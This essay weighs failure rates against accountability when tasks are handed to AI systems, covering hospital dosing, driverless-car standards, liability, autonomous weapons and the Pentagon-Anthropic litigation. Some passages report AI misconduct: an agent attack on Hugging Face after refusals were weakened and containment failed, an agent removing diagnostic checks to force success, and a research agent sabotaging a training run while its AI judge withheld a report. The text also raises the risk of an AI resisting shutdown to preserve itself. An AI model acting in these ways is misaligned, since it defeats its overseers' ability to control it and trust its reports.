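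Durán and Pozzi object that it is unfair to treat every error as a broken promise, because systems that learn and adapt can behave in ways their developers couldn't foresee. But developers can still commit to things that don't require foresight, such as testing a system carefully, monitoring it in use, and withdrawing it if it turns out to be dangerous.

For the dosing program, such commitments would differ by group. Its designers would have to tell hospitals about known faults and limits, even when this costs sales. Testers would have to look for failures that would embarrass whoever pays them, and report the runs they discarded. Regulators would have to act on bad results even when the product is popular.

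A failure rate gives little information about how a maker responds when it finds a fault. Suppose two makers sell dosing programs that each fail once in a million doses, and each maker discovers that its program misreads weights in pounds. One warns every hospital the same day. The other says nothing until its next release, three months later. If no hospital enters a weight in pounds during those months, both programs will still have the same failure rate, and the hospitals cannot tell from those rates that one maker knowingly left their patients at risk.

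The hospital can't avoid the problem by relying only on the failure rate, because people produce that number too. Justified reliance on a machine therefore usually requires trusting some people or having good reasons to think their incentives will keep them honest.

### Who answers for a failure

People usually hold someone responsible for harm only if that person could have foreseen it and had some control over it. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. He reasoned that the makers can't predict what such a machine will do and the operators can't control it, so it would be unfair to hold either responsible.

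Ryan replies that a car company can't avoid responsibility for a crash by saying that its car made the decision. The company chose to sell a car whose behaviour it couldn't fully predict, and it could have tested the car longer or sold it with tighter limits. He considers it a benefit if responsibility makes companies more cautious. His reply works well for the duty to prevent harm and pay for it, but less well for personal blame, since a programmer who followed good practice may have done nothing wrong.

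The July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much people can decide even when a machine selects each step. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions, and no person directed any of them individually, according to *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026). But OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced attacks, weakened its tendency to refuse them, and relied on containment that failed. DeBardeleben therefore objects to saying that the model "went rogue", because this misplaces accountability.

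People can also hold the wrong person responsible for a system's failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system despite having little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

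The Tempe crash fits this description in part. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. She had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame, but she hadn't decided to delay the emergency braking or remove the second person from the car. A pharmacist who approves a thousand doses a day could end up in a similar position if the hospital keeps her mainly to have someone sign for each dose.

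### A delegate with nothing to lose

DeBardeleben, of Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that institutions delegate to people partly because those people have something to lose. A scientist tempted to hide a problem in a simulation knows that doing so could damage her career. An AI agent has no career, and although its operators can retrain it or shut it down, that is an engineering repair. Other people bear the consequences of its actions. DeBardeleben calls this difference accountability asymmetry.

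In one example, an agent has to fix a failed physics simulation. It could make the program finish by loosening a tolerance or removing a diagnostic check, but either change might hide evidence that the physics is wrong. Even an agent that can predict this may take the shortcut if it is rewarded for finishing.

Fear of consequences prevents only some human failures. A tired nurse who mistypes a dose hasn't decided to take a risk, so threatening her job does little to prevent the slip. The asymmetry between people and autonomous systems therefore matters most for deliberate shortcuts. Even there, people are an imperfect standard, since fear did not deter the Volkswagen employees who hid emissions-cheating software for years.

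Training may also discourage an agent from taking shortcuts. If tests showed that an agent hid problems less often than scientists do, it would be strange to prefer the scientists merely because they could lose their jobs. But such tests cover only the situations the testers thought of. A person who worries about her future has a reason to be careful in unfamiliar situations too, whereas an agent's training may not carry over to them.

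DeBardeleben warns that if developers gave an AI system a stake in its own future, such as concern for its survival or reputation, it might resist shutdown or conceal its defects. He prefers to separate the process that proposes an action from the one that approves it. This helps only if the two differ in ways that keep them from failing together. In one of Anthropic's simulated experiments, a research agent sabotaged a training run it opposed, and the AI judge that reviewed its work chose not to report the sabotage because it had the same objection.

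### What liability and insurance can replace

One response is to make companies pay for the harm their systems cause. Aviation manages without punishing autopilots. DeBardeleben agrees that liability is necessary, but points out that it influences what a system does only through what the company did beforehand. A company that expects to pay for a wrong dose has a reason to install a limiter. If it doesn't install one, the threat of a lawsuit has no effect on the program when it calculates the dose.

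The incentive is also too weak if many victims never receive compensation. Suppose an overdose does $2 million of harm, but only one victim in four can prove what happened and wins the full amount. The maker then expects to pay $500,000 per overdose. Spending $1 million to prevent one would benefit society but lose the maker money. Courts could correct this by awarding four times the harm, if they knew how many victims went uncompensated. Even then, a company with $50 million can't pay for $500 million of harm, so it has little financial reason to worry about the other $450 million.

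Compulsory insurance helps when the maker can't pay, because the insurer can. An insurer may also inspect the program and charge a careless maker more. But it needs data to set a price, and Jang's study of driverless taxis showed how little is available in a new city. Insurance can even give the maker less reason to take precautions if premiums don't reflect them.

Shared faults make such insurance harder to provide. Suppose each of 500 hospitals has a 1% chance per year of a $10 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays an average of $50 million a year, and pays more than $120 million in only about one year in 500. If the claims would instead all come from one shared fault, the average is the same, but the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $5 billion. It might respond by capping what it pays, which would leave the victims of a shared fault without full compensation.

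People also expect more than money after a breach of trust. As Durán and Pozzi note, someone whose doctor or friend has let them down can rightly demand an explanation or an apology. A court can order a company to pay and hand over documents, but it can't make the company care about what happened. Still, a company that explains its mistake and changes its practice has given patients some reason to trust it again.

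### If trust is only well-grounded reliance

If trust is just well-grounded reliance, the hospital needs only sound evidence of how often the system fails with its own patients and how likely the maker is to conceal faults. On this view, honesty matters because it affects how many patients are harmed. "Trustworthy AI" would then mean reliable AI from sources with good incentives, and a machine could in principle deserve more trust than any pharmacist.

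If trust requires commitment or goodwill, a perfect record is not enough. A patient harmed by the program may be entitled to have someone explain what happened and accept responsibility for it, and the hospital would have to decide who that is before using the program. Some uses might be wrong even if errors were very rare. Durán and Pozzi argue that a judge who sentenced someone because of the curve of their nose would violate due process, however accurate the software was.

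The two views could lead the hospital to different choices. Suppose one program fails once in a million doses, and its maker disclaims all responsibility. Another fails twice in a million, and its maker investigates every error and answers to the patient. If both figures are sound and will stay the same, someone who sees trust as well-grounded reliance should choose the first program. Someone who thinks patients are entitled to more could choose the second, but at 2,000 doses a day that choice would mean about three extra wrong doses every four years.

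## When a low failure rate justifies delegation

The hospital could also buy neither program and leave the doses to its pharmacists. The simplest rule for choosing is to delegate when the system's expected harm and other costs add up to less than the person's:

p(system) × H(system) + C(system) < p(person) × H(person) + C(person)

Here p is the probability of failure in one decision, H is the average harm a failure does, and C covers everything else, such as wages and delays.

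Suppose a pharmacist gets one dose in 1,000 wrong and her time costs $1 a dose, while a program gets one in 10,000 wrong and costs 10 cents a dose. If a wrong dose does $20,000 of harm on average, each dose costs $21 with the pharmacist and $2.10 with the program, including expected harm, so the hospital should delegate. But the two may make different kinds of error. If the program orders large overdoses that do twelve times as much harm as the pharmacist's mostly small slips, its cost rises to $24.10 a dose and the pharmacist is the better choice.

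The hospital should also compare every available arrangement. In the original example, if a pharmacist checked the program's doses, caught 60% of its errors and never changed a correct dose, the cost would be $1.90, slightly less than with the program alone.

### Ten losses or a chance of losing everything

The rule uses only averages, so it can miss a large difference in how losses occur. Suppose 10,000 decisions each put one thing of value at risk. People err independently, once in 1,000 decisions. A system errs only once in 10,000, but all its copies run the same software under the same conditions, so they all succeed or all fail.

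| | People | System |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of losses | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of no losses | 1 in 22,000 | 9,999 in 10,000 |
| Chance of more than 20 losses | about 1 in 630 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of losing all 10,000 | practically zero | 1 in 10,000 |

When the risk is that 10,000 parcels go to the wrong address, the system is clearly better. A company that sends a batch that size every day would lose about 100,000 parcels in 27 years with people and an average of 10,000 with the system, and it could survive one terrible day. An organisation should choose the option with the lower average loss when losses add up and it can recover from the worst case.

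A low failure rate gives some reason to delegate even when lives are at stake. If each decision concerns a different patient, the system cuts every patient's risk from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Every patient should therefore choose it, even one who cares only about her own survival.

The case for people depends on a total loss being worse than the same number of separate losses. If losing all 10,000 at once is K times as bad as losing them separately, the system's expected harm is equal to K separate losses, compared with 10 for people. People are therefore the better choice only if K is more than 10. A hospital can treat ten overdoses in the same week, but most of the patients might die if it had 10,000 on the same day. If the 10,000 are the whole population of an island, a total loss also ends their community and leaves nobody to rebuild it.

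Evidence for the system's average is also harder to get. If all copies succeed or fail together each day, a million correct decisions over 100 days amount to only 100 independent trials. The zero-failure rule then supports only the claim that the system fails on at most about 3% of days. At that rate it would lose about 300 of every 10,000, thirty times as many as people do. A buyer who doesn't know whether the copies fail together can't tell which of these calculations applies.

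### Required failure rates in standards

Regulators and standards bodies often set a maximum failure rate without comparing the system to a person. The limit usually depends on how bad the failure would be. The airliner limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies only to failures that could destroy the aircraft. The same European guidance allows a failure once in 10 million hours if it could seriously injure or kill a few people, and about once in 100,000 hours if it greatly increases the crew's workload. European rules also require that no single failure can destroy the aircraft, however unlikely that failure is. This protects passengers if somebody has miscalculated the probability.

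IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. Each level has one target failure range for equipment that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency valve, and another for equipment in frequent or continuous use.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour in frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
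| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers choose the level by working backwards from a tolerable risk. If an unprotected hazard would kill someone every 10 years and the owner will accept one death in 5,000 years, the protection may fail on at most one demand in 500, or 2 × 10⁻³, which is level 2. People still have to decide whether one death in 5,000 years is acceptable, because that can't be derived from the standard.

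Engineers can calculate whether hardware meets these limits, but they can't calculate whether a design has few enough systematic faults. For those faults, the standard prescribes design, review and testing methods that get stricter at each level. Airliner software is certified in a similar way. A level 3 label on a program therefore means that its developers followed the level 3 methods. It doesn't require anyone to have measured a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

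A limit on failures per hour doesn't cap the total harm. Airliners fly about 90 million hours a year, so a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all their systems together would permit about nine disasters a year. If traffic tripled, it would permit 27. A regulator who wants to cap the total has to tighten the limit as use grows.

### The careful and competent driver

Britain has chosen a human benchmark for driverless vehicles. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the transport secretary to publish principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make such vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and Britain's roads safer than they would otherwise be.

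A sober, rested and attentive driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Suppose those people do 5% of the driving and cause 40% of the injuries. The other drivers then cause 60% of the injuries over 95% of the distance, so their injury rate is 63% of the average. A driverless car that causes 20% fewer injuries per mile than average would still cause 27% more than the other drivers.

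The Law Commissions, which advise the British government on legal reform, had also considered requiring automated vehicles to be safer overall than the average driver, or to match a driver who is never at fault in an accident. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the standard at a careful and competent driver in its draft principles of June 2026. The department argues that nobody has defined a higher standard in measurable terms, and that demanding one would delay vehicles that could make roads safer. A draft United Nations regulation, which could take effect in early 2027, uses the same benchmark.

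The department also decided against a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions. British trials are too small to show whether a vehicle meets such a target, police crash data are unreliable in some regions, and crash counts arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a vehicle. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about how a vehicle should drive, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

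The advantage of a standard based on behaviour is that a car can fail it by driving past a stopped school bus, even if nobody gets hurt. Its weakness is that the department assumes vehicles that behave like careful drivers will collectively be as safe as those drivers. Examiners can watch a car handle only a limited number of situations, so they could easily miss a fault that appears in one road layout in a hundred.

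The phrase needs explaining. Csuvar, Houghton and colleagues, who held public workshops for the department, report that people lack a clear definition of the benchmark. According to the department, participants found it somewhat ambiguous, but accepted it more readily once they knew it set a higher standard than the average driver's.

The standard is not yet in effect. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. In October, the trade association techUK wrote in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) that the department would analyse the responses and that Parliament must approve the final statement.

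### Whether beating the average driver is enough

The argument for a lower standard is that waiting leads to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, compares introducing driverless cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early introduction saved more lives in nearly all the scenarios they modelled.

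Suppose a country has 1,000 road deaths a year, and driverless cars could do a tenth of the driving. If they are 20% safer than the drivers they replace, they prevent 20 deaths a year. Waiting five years for cars that are 80% safer would mean 100 more deaths, and even if it started early, the country could still switch to the better cars after five years. Waiting is better only if starting early delays the better cars. If a shocking early crash led to a ban that delayed them by two years, 160 more people would die, which is more than the 100 saved by starting early.

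The calculation also depends on which drivers the cars replace. Cars that are 20% safer than the average driver could increase deaths if they mostly replace sober taxi drivers. If the cars mostly take people home from bars, they could save more lives than they would by replacing average drivers. A company can influence this by choosing where and when its cars operate.

One objection is that a lower total can hide a greater risk to some people. Suppose human drivers kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians over a given distance, and driverless cars would kill 30 occupants and 40 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 30%, but pedestrian deaths would rise by a third, and the benefit would go to people who chose to get into a car. Waymo's published figures show large reductions for pedestrians and cyclists too, so this trade-off is not inevitable, but we can't rule it out from an overall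 crash rate alone.

The British draft addresses this only partly. The department says that safer roads overall should not come at any group's expense, but its sixth principle rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in a group's risk, which could permit a smaller one. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, lawyers Clinch and Chamberlayne also criticise the next principle, under which vehicles should be "considerate" around children, cyclists and others at greater risk. They consider this weaker than the standard of a careful and competent driver, and want the principles to recognise these road users expressly as a group.

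Another objection is that a good average can hide negligence. If a driver ran a red light, a court wouldn't excuse her because she had driven safely for 30 years. Engineer Philip Koopman and lawyer William Widen have proposed a "reasonable driver" standard, under which a computer driver would owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver. A company whose car ran a red light would then be negligent even if its cars crashed half as often as human drivers.

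Banning such a car completely could hurt more people by putting worse drivers in its place. That is a good argument against a complete ban, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault unfixed. A regulator can use the average failure rate to decide whether the cars may operate at all, and individual violations to decide what the company must repair or stop doing. California's freeway ban on Waymo roughly followed this approach.

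### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the hardest case because they meet almost none of the conditions that make a failure rate useful. Nobody can undo a mistaken killing. Drones that share software can all make the same mistake at once, and the enemy will look for inputs that cause it. Armies keep much of their testing secret, so outsiders can't check a claimed rate the way IIHS checked Waymo's.

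The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) sets out the Pentagon's rules. Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The Pentagon calls such a weapon human-supervised if an operator can watch it and halt an attack. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a person has selected.

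All of these weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can meet this requirement by assessing the surroundings, deciding that using the weapon there would be lawful, and then letting it operate without anyone approving each attack.

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, on 26 February, that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Better reliability could remove that objection, and he offered to work with the Pentagon on improving it. He also wrote that the weapons would need oversight and guardrails that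 did not yet exist, so a lower failure rate alone would not have satisfied him. The Congressional Research Service noted in April that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) raises some objections that depend on performance. It argues that autonomous weapons would have difficulty distinguishing civilians from combatants, and that biased algorithms could disproportionately harm women, people of colour and people with disabilities. It also argues that the systems' opacity and unpredictability would make it hard to hold any operator or developer accountable. A lower failure rate would reduce wrongful deaths, but it wouldn't establish who is accountable for the rest.

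### Judging a weapon together with its users

Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that critics should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a particular task in the hands of a particular user, not just whether it is reliable. The right comparison is then between soldiers with autonomous weapons and soldiers with conventional ones.

A calculation shows how much the user's choices matter. Suppose a drone attacks 99% of the military vehicles it meets and mistakenly attacks 1% of the civilian ones. The table shows what happens when it meets 10,000 vehicles in each of two places.

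| Place | Military vehicles attacked | Civilian vehicles attacked | Civilian share of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert front, where 90% of vehicles are military | 8,910 of 9,000 | 10 of 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Town, where 1% are military | 99 of 100 | 99 of 9,900 | 50% |

For each type of vehicle, the drone's error rate is the same in both places. Where a commander sends it determines whether it kills mostly soldiers or as many civilians as soldiers.

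Wood's comparison could favour autonomous weapons in some cases, since soldiers firing artillery at a place they can't see also kill civilians. But reliable figures for either side of the comparison are hard to get in a war. His argument also only partly answers the accountability objection. A commander who sends the drone into the town can be held responsible for that decision. But the responsibility gap remains if the drone fails in the desert in a way nobody could have foreseen, because it is much less clear who is to blame.

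Sources disagree about whether the Pentagon still requires human judgment. Human Rights Watch wrote that a January 2026 memo on AI had "apparently" removed the requirement, but the Congressional Research Service still described the requirement as current in April. It added that the defense secretary must notify Congress within 30 days of changing the directive that contains it. The requirement therefore probably remains formally in place, but the memo may affect how seriously officials apply it.

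### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's main argument is that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, makes this an argument about accountability in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It says a company can decline the military's business, but shouldn't become part of military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations.

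This is a reasonable argument about control, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. But it is no reason to think the technology works, since an official can be entitled to order the use of a weapon that misidentifies its targets.

On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results under different laws:

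- On 27 August, a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim". The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*.
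- On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon can therefore keep removing Anthropic's models and bar contractors from using them in its work.

The rulings are compatible because the laws define the risk differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" and doesn't require bad intentions.

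Unreliability also came up in the Washington case, but as an argument for the Pentagon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at a hearing in May, one judge worried that the model was still unpredictable and another called it a "black box". Anthropic had treated unpredictability as a reason to keep its model out of autonomous weapons, but the judges suggested it could justify excluding the company from the Pentagon's supply chain. Neither ruling sets a reliability standard for weapons.

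*Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The request was still pending two days later, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

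The Pentagon is expanding its use of unmanned systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite the military's scattered drone programs. An internal memo of 30 November calls for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Many unmanned systems have a human operator, so these drones won't necessarily all choose their own targets. But Greenberg Traurig's *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026) says the plan emphasises rapid testing and fielding, which leaves less time to discover how the systems fail.

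International rules will take longer. On 21 November, countries meeting in Geneva gave experts two years to draft an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, but didn't agree to make it legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding commitments, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). The forum works by consensus, so any one country can block a proposal.

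Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. The committee wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Engineers might exempt a weapon from the first ban by making it more predictable, but the second would apply however rarely the weapon made a mistake.

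### Conditions for handing over a task

A system that fails less often than the people it replaces can still fail in ways that nobody predicted, so whoever delegates to it should limit the harm a failure can do. One way is to give it authority only where there is evidence that it works. The British draft says vehicles should drive themselves only within the limits of their design, and should have a plan for when they might exceed them. The hospital could let its program dose adults, up to a fixed maximum, and leave newborns to the pharmacists until it has enough newborn doses on record. A commander could confine an autonomous weapon to a stretch of sea without civilian ships and set a time for it to switch off.

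A system should have more freedom where people can reverse its mistakes. A program that drafts prescriptions can act alone if a nurse has time to cancel them, but one that injects a drug can't take the dose back. For irreversible actions, the owner can add a delay or require a person's approval, provided that person has the time and information to disagree. Neither may be practical for a weapon that has to stop an incoming missile within seconds. The case for delegating is stronger for such a weapon, because the alternative may be no defence, and missiles are easier than soldiers to tell apart from civilians.

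Somebody must also keep checking whether the original evidence still applies. British law requires the transport secretary to publish a yearly assessment of how driverless vehicles perform. A fault shared by many cars could persist for a year between assessments, so companies and regulators also need faster warnings, including records of near misses and of how often the cars met each situation. The Pentagon applies a similar idea to software. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that since 8 September, Pentagon teams have had to record which models and versions they used and treat AI-written code as unverified until someone has reviewed it.

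A staged release can greatly reduce the loss from a shared failure. In the example of 10,000 decisions, the owner could let the system make 100 and check the results before allowing the rest. If the failure shows up in those 100, it causes 100 losses instead of 10,000, and the average loss falls from 1 to 0.01. The method doesn't work if the harm takes months to appear, or if an attacker waits until the system is in use everywhere. London is at an early stage of such a release. Since 3 September, passengers have been able to book self-driving taxis through Uber, but each has a licensed safety driver who can intervene, according to Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026).

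Before the system starts work, everyone affected should be able to find out who will be responsible for it. Mondaq's *Driverless Trucks And Vans* explains that British law divides this responsibility between two organisations when nobody in the vehicle can take over. An authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the technology, and a licensed operator is responsible for running the service. If mud covers a van's sensor, investigators would still have to establish which organisation should have prevented it, but neither could blame a driver.

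Liability is less clear while a safety driver is on board. A 2018 law lets people injured by a vehicle that was driving itself claim from its insurer without proving negligence. Anthony Gold, a London law firm, doubts that the law covers the new taxis, because a person is still supposed to be watching the road. Someone hurt by one might have to prove that a person or company was at fault.
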